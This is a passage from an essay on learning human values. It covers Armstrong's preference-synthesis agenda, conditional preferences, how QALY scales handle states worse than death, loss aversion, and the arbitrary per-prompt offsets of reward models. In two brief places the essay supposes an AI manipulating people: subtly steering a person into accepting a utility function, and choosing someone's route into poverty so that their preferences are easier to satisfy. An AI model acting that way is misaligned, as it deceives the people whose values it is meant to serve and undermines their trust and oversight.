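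The same would apply to the rules that move the zero of each chain. By default the offset between plenty and poverty is 0, and with both rules it is 6. If the AI averaged the two versions with equal weights, the offset would be 3. Poverty with a good safety net would then be worth 1.5 and a needs-met world with little social connection only 0.5, so the AI would still choose poverty. This could happen even if the person held exactly the right meta-preferences, because the AI would also give weight to a default they had never heard of.

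Armstrong finds another kind of self-reference more worrying in practice, which is that most people have at least a weak preference for rejecting any values a machine says are theirs. He suggests involving the person in building the utility function, and also raises the possibility of the AI subtly manipulating them into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and have more reason to rebel. That seems right, and for poverty and plenty the manipulation would be pointless, since people would readily accept a function that reflected their view that destitution is worse, though they would rightly object to the equal averages.

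### When the person has no meta-preference

Many people may have no view about which of their preferences should prevail, like Frankfurt's wanton. The agenda concedes that most people haven't thought deeply about how to synthesise preferences, and that designers may have to use their own judgement. This is a strong reason to rely on an ordinary preference for the offset, since almost anyone can compare poverty with plenty but few people have an opinion about where the zero of a chain should be.

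People can also have bad meta-preferences. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences in such cases. But someone then has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and the person's own preferences can't fully determine that.

It isn't always clear what counts as a meta-preference, either. In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) ranked the Star Wars films and then examined how he had done it. He had no ranking in mind beforehand, and he thought it would have come out quite differently in another mood. He found three possible meta-preferences behind it: to avoid circular rankings, to favour criteria he could defend in public, and to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. He didn't achieve the last, because the film lost every comparison with films outside its own trilogy.

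Armstrong wondered whether these were genuine meta-preferences, since the second was partly subconscious and the third looked like an ordinary preference. He wrote that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed work. Gordon Seidoh Worley, a commenter, doubted that people have meta-preferences that behave in any systematic way. Armstrong asked how Worley would classify "I want to want to write". Worley called it a statistical regularity over statistical regularities over preferences.

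Under the agenda, the AI has to classify each statement correctly because the classification determines what the statement can change. The statement "poverty should never come out ahead" moves the offset if the AI classifies it as an ordinary preference. If the AI classifies it as a standard meta-preference, it can only change weights, and the offset stays at 0.

### Steiner's doubts about designing the parts by hand

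Steiner's wider criticism is that the agenda has too many parts of this kind. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* compares it with the early history of image recognition. For a long time researchers designed features by hand and tried to make the internal steps understandable. The approach that eventually worked used much larger models, more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. Steiner likes the agenda more than most proposals for learning human values, but he suspects it would be better to drop some of the details and leave those problems to big models.

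He is especially wary of meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each additional layer makes him trust the system less. He thinks the agenda needs these layers because it has no explicit model of the person to keep everything consistent. It uses a series of isolated questions, with no record of earlier answers, and relies on people's statements about their preferences to reconcile the answers.

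The equal averages support his criticism. A large model trained on human writing would almost certainly learn that people consider extreme poverty worse than plenty. Armstrong's method leaves this out because it takes two preferences in isolation and applies a rule chosen for mathematical convenience. But the rule was explicit, so a commenter could easily find the fault by reading the formula and seeing what it did to good and bad worlds.

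Steiner also doesn't think a better learning algorithm would be enough. A commenter on his post argued that aligning an AI is essentially a problem of generalising well, which machine learning has to solve anyway. Steiner replied that the training data alone don't determine how to generalise beyond them. The missing information has to come from the model and the way people train it. The offset between plenty and poverty is an example of such information.

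The commenter proposed that the system should find every generalisation that seems reasonable, create examples on which they differ, and ask people about those. This would work well for the eight worlds and would need no meta-preference. The candidate utility functions would match on social connection and safety nets but differ on poverty and plenty, so the system would ask about poverty and plenty.

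Steiner worries that, under this proposal, the questions the system is least certain about would tend to be the ones people find hardest, and that it might treat their confused answers as strong evidence. People can easily say whether poverty is worse than plenty, but it is much harder to say how much risk of mass poverty a society should accept for the sake of more social connection. The size of the offset depends on the answer to that harder question.

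## Can preferences about bad situations be read as conditional?

Most people would take "in extreme poverty, a good safety net is better" to rank poor worlds with a safety net above poor worlds without one. Someone can accept that ranking and still think poverty is terrible. On this reading, both opening statements are conditional preferences, and the equal averages come only from converting them into numbers. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied conditional preferences for decades, and their work shows how much this reading can explain.

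### Other things being equal

While choosing a living-room table with his wife, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson said that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote his story in *CP-nets* to introduce preferences that hold *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal".

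Georg Henrik von Wright built an early logic of such preferences in the 1960s. Under one of its rules, amplification, someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella must also prefer it when they would have boots with either one, and when they would have boots with neither. But they may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, because the boots are no longer held equal. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) captures this by grouping worlds that are alike in everything held constant and comparing worlds only within a group.

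Armstrong's preference for more smiles works the same way, as a commenter on *Toy model piece #1* pointed out. But Armstrong then gives all the groups the same average, while the logicians don't compare the groups.

A preference can hold "other things being equal" or only "other things being normal". Someone who generally prefers red wine to white may make an exception for fish, so the general preference doesn't settle what they want with fish. If someone who has never gone hungry says "more social connection is better", they could be expressing either kind of preference. The preference covers poor worlds if it holds other things being equal, but may not if it holds only other things being normal. An AI would have to ask whether this person would still want more social connection if they were destitute.

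"Plenty is better than poverty" is ambiguous as well. Van Benthem and colleagues list eight ways to get from a ranking of worlds to a comparison of classes, and three of them give very different results for the eight worlds and the class-ranking weight *w*:

- Some needs-met world is better than some poverty world. This is already true at *w* = 0, in the function the commenter objected to.
- For every poverty world there is a better needs-met world. This requires any *w* above 0.
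- Every needs-met world is better than every poverty world. This requires *w* above 3.

### A network with two variables

Another comment under Armstrong's post recommended conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, and noted that they don't produce a utility function. Each variable in a CP-net has a table of preferences. To fill it in, the user names the other variables that affect her preference about that variable, called its parents, then ranks the variable's values for each combination of the parents' values. Each ranking assumes that all other variables stay the same.

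In a simple example, one variable is whether people have their needs met or live in extreme poverty, and the other is whether they have support, meaning help they can count on from their neighbours or the state. Suppose a person prefers support in both cases. The four possible worlds form six pairs. If she hasn't compared having needs met with poverty, the network ranks only the two pairs that differ in support alone. If she adds that having needs met is better than poverty, other things being equal, it ranks three more. The remaining pair is needs met without support against poverty with support, and her stated preferences are consistent with ranking either one higher. This is much like the choice in which Armstrong's function ranked a safety net above everyone's food and shelter.

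The network can rank this last pair if she wants support in poverty but would rather people managed without it once their needs are met. The full ranking, from best to worst, is then plenty without support, plenty with support, poverty with support, and poverty without support. Boutilier and colleagues get a complete ranking in the same way from a preference about soup and a preference about wine that depends on the soup.

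With these opposite preferences, she also can't be indifferent between plenty and poverty, other things being equal. If she were indifferent, one could start from poverty with support, take away the support (worse), switch to plenty (no change), add support (worse again) and switch back to poverty (no change), so poverty with support would be worse than itself. Equal averages therefore don't mean that she is indifferent between the classes. When the averages are equal, Armstrong's chain formula ranks plenty above poverty if there is no support and below it if there is.

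It also matters whether a blank in a table means that the person stated no preference or that she is indifferent. The opening statements leave two blanks: safety nets when needs are met, and social connection in poverty. Suppose she prefers plenty, other things being equal, and is indifferent about both blanks. Adding a safety net to a lonely needs-met world that lacks one then makes no difference to her. Replacing plenty with poverty makes that world worse, and adding social connection makes no difference. She therefore prefers the worst needs-met world to the best poverty world, so the two classes are fully separated.

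If the blanks mean that the person stated no preference, this argument fails at its first step, because a poor but close-knit village may then still rank above well-fed solitary confinement. Armstrong's sum ignores friendships in poor worlds, so it treats the blanks as indifference. Reading them as unstated preferences seems closer to what the person meant.

### What the numbers add

A utility-valued network needs more information. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) score the values in each row of a table from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They then stretch each row by a multiplicative weight and shift it by an additive weight. Suppose support is worth 2 when needs are met and 10 in extreme poverty. Let *d* be the total shift between the two classes' worlds without support.

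| World | *d* = 4 | *d* = 9 | *d* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs met, support | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| Needs met, no support | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Extreme poverty, support | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extreme poverty, no support | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *d* = 4 both classes average 5, as under Armstrong's default. But this contradicts her preference for plenty, because when both worlds have support, poverty scores 10 and plenty 6. *UCP-Networks* excludes such cases by requiring a gain in a parent variable to be at least as large as any loss it could cause in the value of the variables that depend on it. Here *d* + 2 must be at least 10, so *d* must be at least 8, or above 8 if she strictly prefers plenty.

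The preference for plenty therefore sets a lower limit on the offset but doesn't determine its exact value. At *d* = 9, all her stated preferences are satisfied, but poverty with support still ranks above plenty without it. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to supply the structure of the network and the values within each row without much trouble, but their system has to ask users about the weights.

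### The gentle murderer

In 1984, Forrester published a moral puzzle with the same structure. Killing is forbidden, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently. The two rules seem compatible, yet Prakken and Sergot explain in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, has no obvious way to state them consistently. If someone kills, they ought to kill gently, and because killing gently is killing, it follows that they ought to kill, which contradicts the ban. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies when another obligation is violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives an everyday example, that if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise.

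Standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 ranked them instead. On this approach, as described in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021), B is obligatory given A when B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. For example, a ranking can put no killing first, gentle killing second and brutal killing third. The best worlds overall have no killing, and the best worlds with killing have gentle killing, so one ranking satisfies both "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently".

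Gentle killing is still unacceptable on this account. In a variant from Prakken and Sergot, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. An owner with a white fence obeys the second rule but still has to pay a fine for breaking the first. Similarly, a safety net can improve a poor country, but the country's poverty still counts fully against it.

But the puzzle includes a ban on killing, and the opening statements have no equivalent. Without the ban, a ranking could put gentle killing first, above not killing at all, and still satisfy the remaining rule. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) defines an obligation to do *q* given *p* as a preference for "*p* and *q*" over "*p* and not *q*". This preference doesn't make *p* or *q* obligatory, and it doesn't forbid *p*. Armstrong's third preference, that poverty is worse, is therefore needed to serve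 the same purpose as the ban.

Even a ban constrains only which worlds are best. In the support example, "everyone's needs ought to be met" puts plenty with support at the top, but plenty without support can rank anywhere below it, even below poverty without support. The other-things-equal preference in the CP-net at least ruled out that last ranking.

A puzzle by Chisholm, one of Parent's examples, leaves a similar gap. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. These rules don't determine whether going unannounced is better than staying at home and saying nothing.

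Prakken and Sergot want further conditions that rank non-ideal worlds by how close they come to better ones. They imagine a rule that a killer should offer a cigarette first, alongside a general ban on offering cigarettes. In their view, breaking the ban on killing gives no reason to ignore the ban on offering cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a preference for social connection would still apply in poverty, which would count in favor of the close-knit village. But they conclude that the standard techniques of this kind of logic can't supply the conditions they want.

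If two worlds remain unranked, the instruction "choose the best" is ambiguous. Parent distinguishes a world that is at least as good as every alternative from a world that no alternative beats. If the only options are plenty without support and poverty with support, and they are unranked, then neither is best in the first sense and both are best in the second. An AI following the instruction would have no acceptable choice under the first meaning and would be free to choose poverty under the second.

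### Too little information for one ranking

In *A problem about preference*, the philosopher Anthony Gillies argues that ordinary situations don't contain enough information to determine an overall ranking. In his example, you promise an editor that you'll review a paper. Given the promise, reviewing is better than not reviewing, and you plainly ought to do it. But you may have no view on whether reviewing is better in general, or on unrelated matters. Gillies calls such preferences "chunky" and rejects three ways of building an overall ranking from them. His examples don't include poverty, but the same methods apply to it.

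The first method ranks one world at least as high as another if it satisfies every preference that the other satisfies. Gillies objects that this method can't handle exceptions. Suppose it is better to go to the pub, but better to stay away on Sundays. On a Sunday you should stay away, but going and staying away each violate one preference, so the method can't rank them. In the poverty example, a world of plenty can't violate a preference about poverty, and a world of poverty can't violate one about plenty. Poverty with support therefore violates no preference and again falsely ties for first place with plenty with support, even though this method involves no averaging.

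His second method considers every ranking that respects the preferences and accepts only the conclusions that hold in all of them. It handles Sundays correctly. It also does not rank plenty against poverty, which is appropriate if the person hasn't ranked them. But on a rainy Sunday the method no longer recommends staying away from the pub, because some of the rankings favour the pub on rainy Sundays, although nobody holds that preference. Similarly, an AI using this method in a poor country would lose its reason to favour a safety net as soon as it learned that it was raining there.

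The third method ranks every world as high as the preferences allow, so rain no longer affects the ranking. But it puts poverty with support back at the top, because neither stated preference counts against it. Adding an unconditional preference for plenty lowers poverty with support only to a tie with plenty without support. Gillies objects that we have no right to assume every world is as good as the stated preferences permit. The objection is especially strong here, because the only reason the person didn't say poverty is bad is that nobody asked.

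Gillies thinks one must either give up the direct link between obligation and preference or rethink what preferences can be. An AI could adopt a modest version of the second option by using each preference only where its condition is settled. If a country will be poor whatever the AI does, the AI can use the preference about safety nets without a complete ranking of all worlds.

### Whose preference is it?

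Even a preference that is conditional on being poor may depend on who is judging. Armstrong describes a person who expects to save if poor but would actually spend, which gives two conflicting entries for the same row of a preference table.

A person who became poor would know more about poverty than they do now, but they may never become poor. Their preferences might also depend on whether they became poor through medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or one bad investment. Because a world includes its history, each route to poverty could have its own row of preferences. But an AI that could influence the route might then choose the one that produced the preferences easiest to satisfy.

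Relying on the present self avoids this danger, but it could leave someone who can't afford dinner bound by a savings plan they made when they were rich, and angry at their earlier self for making it. Armstrong hopes the synthesis will be acceptable whichever view it favours. For something as practical as saving, it would probably help to ask people whose poverty the AI had no part in, although they can't be certain what this particular person would want.

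None of these answers determines the offset in utility between the poverty worlds and the worlds of plenty. A preference for spending over saving only ranks the poverty worlds against each other.

Armstrong's advice about ambiguous distant situations affects the offset because an AI following it would avoid a whole class of worlds. He imagines computer copies of people that resemble the originals but have lost much in the copying. Human flourishing might have disappeared altogether, so it may be best to avoid such a future without working out exactly which preferences apply in it.

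One could treat poverty in the same way, since a person's present self and the self they would be if poor disagree about saving. This would push the offset in the right direction for the wrong reason, because the penalty would come from confusion about savings and not from hunger. For someone who is poor now, wealth is the distant situation, and they may be just as wrong about what they would want if they were rich, so an AI that avoided every such disagreement might keep them poor. Armstrong limits the advice to moral ambiguity, which probably excludes both cases, so the offset for poverty has to come from somewhere else.

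### Choosing before the offset is known

The conditional reading removes the false equality, because the two statements no longer imply a comparison between plenty and poverty. An AI may still have to choose between plenty and poverty before it knows the offset. *UCP-Networks* proposes choosing the action that minimizes the largest possible loss across all the weights still consistent with the person's answers.

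Return to the person who values support at 2 in plenty and 10 in poverty. Suppose her preference for plenty puts *d* at 8 or more, and she gives 100 as a loose upper limit. Her society has its needs met but no support. A reform has a 90% chance of adding support and a 10% chance of leaving everyone in poverty with support. Doing nothing is worth *d*, and the reform is worth

0.9(*d* + 2) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.9*d* + 2.8.

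If *d* is 8, doing nothing is worse than the reform by 2. If *d* is 100, the reform is worse than doing nothing by 7.2. The AI should therefore hold off. The two options are equal at *d* = 28, so it only needs to ask her whether her offset is above or below 28. With equal averages, *d* would have been 4, and the AI would have gone ahead with the reform without asking her.

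## What happens when people's valuations of good and bad states are put on one scale?

Health economists have spent decades asking people to compare good and bad states directly, which nobody did in the poverty example. They need one number for every state of health because they measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculated by multiplying the years a patient lives by the value of their health state. Full health has a value of 1 and death 0, so two years at 0.5 count the same as one year in full health. *Drop Dead* (2020) points out that putting death at 0 is a convention, and that it gives any state people consider worse than being dead a negative value.

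Many of these values are for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels of severity for each, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A value set gives each state a number. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) estimated a set for England from interviews with 996 people. In that set, slight trouble walking lowers the value by 0.058, moderate trouble washing and dressing by 0.080, slight trouble with usual activities by 0.050, severe pain by 0.276 and extreme anxiety by 0.289. Full health has a value of 1, so the state with all five problems has a value of 0.247.

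### Comparing illnesses doesn't locate death

Like the preferences about social connection and safety nets, some questions in the English interviews compared states with each other but not with death. Participants saw two health states, with no durations given, and picked the better one. Their answers show which problems matter more. In a simple model with one weight per dimension, these choices gave pain a weight of 0.412 and mobility 0.332, while questions that involved death gave 0.081 and 0.055 respectively. Both kinds of question gave the most weight to pain and to anxiety or depression, but the weights from the paired choices were four to six times larger across the five dimensions. The paired-choice weights have no fixed unit and don't show where death belongs on the scale.

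*Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* uses one further comparison to place death on the scale. Suppose paired choices put one state at 10 and another at 8. If people say that a year in the second is worth 80% of a year in the first, death must be at 0, since 8 is 80% of 10. If they say 60%, death must be at 5, because the two states are then 3 and 5 above it. A third state at 3 is better than death if people say 80% and worse than death if they say 60%, even though the paired choices are the same in both cases.

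### Trading away years of life

The usual way to ask about death is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks a participant to compare ten years in some health state, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the participant finds the two about equal. If that happens at *t* years, the value of the state is *t*/10. Someone who finds five healthy years about equal to ten years in the state values it at 0.5.

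This doesn't work for a state worse than death, because even a healthy life of zero years is then better than ten years in the state. Early studies asked a different question. As *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes it, participants compared dying immediately with spending 10 − *x* years in the state and then *x* years in full health. At the point of indifference, the good and bad years cancel out:

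(10 − *x*) × *v* + *x* × 1 = 0, so *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*).

If five healthy years just make up for five years in the state, the state's value is −1. But as the number of healthy years needed, *x*, approaches 10, the value falls very quickly. The Canadian study measured answers in steps of three months, so the most extreme possible answer was that 9.75 healthy years were needed to make up for three months in the state, which gives a value of −9.75/0.25 = −39.

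A few answers like this can dominate an average. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and a tenth person values it at −39, the average is −3.45, which is far worse than death, even though nine of the ten people put the state halfway between death and full health. Most early studies therefore replaced each negative value *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*). Since 1 − *v* equals 10/(10 − *x*), the new value is −*x*/10, which can't go below −1. The average in the example becomes 0.35.

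*Population preference values for health states*, a British study of a form of leukaemia, instead counted every value below −1 as −1. The two methods give quite different results from the same answers.

| Healthy years needed, *x* | Years in the state | Original value | Rescaled to −*x*/10 | Cut off at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.11 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
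| 8 | 2 | −4 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 9.75 | 0.25 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

The rescaling keeps the order of each person's answers, but it can change whether a population, on average, rates a state as worse than death. Suppose 60% of people value a state at 0.4, and the other 40% say that five healthy years would exactly make up for five years in it, which gives it a value of −1. The average is 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16. Rescaling changes the −1 to −0.5, so the average becomes 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, which is better than death.

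Rescaling also contradicts people's answers. Someone who answered *x* = 5 was indifferent between dying now and living five bad years followed by five healthy ones. The rescaled value of −0.5 makes those ten years worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 QALYs, so a health service using the scale would count them as a considerable benefit to this person. In general the error is *x*²/10 QALYs, so it is largest for the people who consider the state worst. At *x* = 8 it is 6.4 QALYs.

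There was a decent reason to rescale, because it is hard to believe anyone thinks three months of illness cancels out almost ten healthy years. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, which reanalyses Polish data, treats the rescaled negative values as dubious and calls the transformation "rather arbitrary". It proposes dividing each person's answers by the largest loss of value they reported. This is close to min-max normalisation, so everyone's worst state counts equally whether they put it just above death or far below it.

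### Ten healthy years first

Later studies tried to avoid the problem by changing the question. In a lead-time trade-off, the participant compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with *t* healthy years followed by death. If the participant finds the two equally good, 10 + 10*v* = *t*, so the state's value is *v* = (*t* − 10)/10. Someone who is indifferent at *t* = 5 would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and values the state at −0.5.

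The composite version, which Devlin and colleagues used, starts with the ordinary time trade-off for every state and switches to the lead-time question only when a participant considers the state worse than death. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* used the same combination, which is part of an international protocol.

The lead time already limits answers to a minimum of −1, so nobody has to rescale them, but this limit hides information too. A participant who would rather die now than have ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state has no more time to trade, and the interviewer asks nothing further. In the English interviews, this happened in 400 answers (4.0%), while only 145 answers fell between 0 and −0.5. Many of the people who went below 0 therefore went down to −1, and the interviews don't show how much lower they would have gone.

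For a perfectly consistent person, the lead-time question gives the same values as the last column of the table. These values are never higher than the rescaled ones, and at *x* = 5 they are twice as negative. Switching from the old method to the new one should therefore have made the worst health states look worse, but in England they looked better after the switch.

### Three sets of values

Paul Dolan's 1997 UK value set used the older questionnaire, which has three levels of severity and 243 states, and rescaled the negative values. The England set came next and used the composite trade-off. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) used the same method for the newest set, published in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, and interviewed 1,200 adults, mostly by video call.

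| | UK, 1997 | England | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
| States worse than death | 34.6% | 5.1% | about 13% (estimate) |
| Survey respondents in such states | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The estimate comes from figures in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026). The 3,125 values in the newest set average 0.322 with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so about 13% would be negative if they followed a bell curve. The same approximation gives 33% for the 1997 set, close to the true figure. The last row comes from *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), which reports scores for people in two national health surveys. Its figure is much lower than the one above it because hardly anyone is in most of the severe states.

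The finer questionnaire explains only a small part of the fall from 34.6% to 5.1%. When researchers convert answers on the new questionnaire to the 1997 values, 26.7% of the 3,125 states are still rated worse than death. The rest of the fall must come from differences in the people surveyed, the questions they were asked or the statistical methods.

The choice of statistical methods had a large effect on the values. In addition to the deductions for each problem, the 1997 model subtracts 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem on at least one dimension, which applies to 211 of the 243 states. Devlin and colleagues cite an argument that this extra deduction, together with a regression method that didn't suit the data, widened the range of values.

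The researchers had to decide how to treat people who seemed unwilling to give any state a value below 0, which would mean it was worse than death. They assumed that 150 participants who had valued more than one state at exactly 0 might have gone lower, so their model treated those zeros as upper limits. They found that the share of answers worse than death varied between interviewers, which is worrying because whether someone considers a life worse than death shouldn't depend on the interviewer.

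An independent review for the Department of Health and Social Care later criticised the conduct of some interviews and the handling of illogical answers. The review's findings remain contested. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, kept using the 1997 values until it adopted the newest set in August 2026.

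Because of that history, Rowen and colleagues used much stricter checks. Independent reviewers assessed the data throughout, and the study excluded answers that participants marked as ones they would reconsider. Their lowest value is almost exactly twice as far below death as England's. Both studies asked the same basic trade-off question, so the question itself can't explain the difference. The samples, interviews and models all differed, and nobody has separated their effects. Cheng and colleagues also point out that there is no external standard for judging which set is more accurate.

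Most people could answer the questions. Devlin and colleagues excluded only 84 of their 996 participants, either for giving all ten states the same value or for rating the worst state no lower than the mildest. In the Polish study of the newer questionnaire, fewer than 2% failed to put the worst state last. The order is therefore fairly secure, but it is uncertain how far below death the worst states belong. An AI that asked people to compare poverty with plenty would probably get similar results.

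### Extra years and better years

The 1997 set and the newest one have similar lowest values, but the 1997 set averages 0.137 across all its states and the newest averages 0.322. This difference changes which treatments look worth paying for.

Suppose a patient's condition has a value of 0.4 on one scale and 0.6 on another (both values are invented). A drug that gives the patient an extra year in that condition gains 0.4 QALYs on the first scale and 0.6 on the second. A drug that restores full health for a year gains 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The higher value puts the condition further above death and closer to full health, so survival is worth more and a cure is worth less.

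Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the newest values. For 17 decisions about cancer treatments, which mostly extend life, the gain in QALYs rose by an average of 12.5%. For 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that improved life without extending it, the gain fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. A cost increase of that size is easily enough to make NICE reject a treatment it would otherwise recommend.

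The second group's gains fell because the newest set also moves the values of different illnesses closer together. Raising every state by the same amount would not have reduced those gains, because the group's patients are alive either way. The smaller gaps between illnesses make the health example harder than the poverty one, where a new offset doesn't change the gaps within each class.

Even converting answers from one scale to another can put a worse state above a better one. In *TRANSITION-LEVEL UTILITY IMPLICATIONS OF THE 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L VALUE SET*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues compared the newest values with the conversion NICE had been using, across 12,500 cases in which one problem gets a level worse and the others stay the same. The conversion gave the worse state a higher value in 11.4% of cases, while the newest values never did.

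The choice of value set hardly matters for most people in England, but it matters more for those in very bad health, who have the most to gain from treatment. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 survey respondents with the England value set and the newest UK one. The average was 0.885 with the England set and 0.891 with the UK set. Among the 159 respondents who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.313 and 0.243.

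NICE's further reason for replacing the 1997 values was that people's priorities have probably changed since the early 1990s. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that mobility and self-care now matter relatively less, and anxiety and usual activities relatively more. It also raises a difficulty that no new survey of this kind can remove, which is that the trade-off questions are about people's own health. When researchers ask instead how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many would put quality of life ahead of longer survival, while the new values tend to favour survival. Someone can answer the two questions differently without contradicting themselves. The same could easily happen with the two statements about poverty and plenty, which also mix a personal judgement with a social one.

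### Gains, losses and mixed gambles

Psychologists found a similar gap in choices about money. In prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, usually what they have now. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's version, published in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), a gain of *x* dollars typically has a value of *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −λ*x*^0.88, where λ is how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size.

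Choices among gains can't reveal λ because it doesn't appear in their values, and choices among losses can't reveal it because λ multiplies both options and cancels out. To find λ, a researcher has to offer a mixed gamble, such as an even chance of winning some amount or losing $100, and ask how large the prize would have to be for the person to accept. Tversky and Kahneman's participants typically wanted about $200. From all the participants' answers, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median λ of 2.25.

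Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) estimated a median λ, the weight people give losses relative to gains, of 2.25, but it had only 25 participants, all graduate students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96. This modest difference can change a decision. If we ignore people's diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts and the way they distort probabilities, someone with a λ of 2.25 turns down an even chance of winning $210 or losing $100, and someone with a λ of 1.96 accepts it.

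Gains and losses both start from zero, so the missing number is a multiplier, not an offset. Health is similar because death is the shared zero point for states better and worse than death. The original question about states worse than death was in effect a mixed gamble spread over time, with bad years as the losses and healthy years as the gains. It measured how heavily people weighed the bad years, but the rescaling then removed much of that information.

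Poverty and plenty have no natural meeting point, so a question comparing them must also fix the offset between their scales. The earlier gamble, in which a society risks mass poverty to gain more social connection, does this. One could also ask how many years out of a hundred the society could spend in poverty with a good safety net, and the rest with much social connection, before the person would prefer a hundred years of little social connection.

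If years add up, as they do in a QALY, a consistent person gives the same percentage both times. Suppose she accepts a risk of at most 1% but up to five years in a hundred. On the scale of the chain formula, her class-ranking preference has a weight of 200 by the first answer and 40 by the second. An AI could still accept a reform with a 0.5% risk of poverty and reject one with a 10% risk, because both answers lead to the same decision in those cases. At 3% they lead to different decisions, and the AI would have to ask her why her answers differ.

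## Does the same gap appear in reward models trained on human comparisons?

Health economists can place death on their scale because they ask people about it. Developers who train language models on human preferences seldom ask the equivalent question, which is whether a good answer to one prompt (the text a user types in) is better than a good answer to another. They usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Those comparisons don't determine the offset between the scores for different prompts.

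### From choices to scores

Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. People find it easier to compare answers than to score them. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still say which of two answers is more accurate.

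The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who called the scores playing strengths. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

P(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*)), where *D* = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

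Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Now add some amount *c*(*x*) to the score of every answer to prompt *x*. The difference becomes

(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)) − (*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *c*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂),

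so every choice is exactly as probable as before. The amount can be different for each prompt. Zhao proves this and concludes that a reward model's zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt".

Suppose one user asks how to spend a free weekend and another, who can't afford food, asks what to do. A hundred people compare two answers to each prompt. For the weekend prompt, 88 prefer the same answer, which requires a reward gap of about 2 between the answers. For the food prompt, 73 do, which requires a gap of about 1.

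| Answer | Each prompt averages 0 | Add 3 to the food prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend, better answer | 1 | 1 |
| Weekend, worse answer | −1 | −1 |
| Food, better answer | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Food, worse answer | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Both columns fit the two hundred choices equally well. But when applied across the prompts, the formula predicts that 62% of people would rate the better weekend answer above the better food answer using the first column, and 8% using the second. Nobody was asked to compare those two answers, so the data can't favour either prediction.

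### What would link the prompts?

The classical condition for a unique set of scores, up to one constant added to all of them, is that the comparison graph is strongly connected. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1957 proof by Ford. The graph has an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison, and it is strongly connected if you can get from any answer to any other by following arrows. In the example, arrows run both ways between the two weekend answers and between the two food answers, but no arrow connects answers to different prompts.

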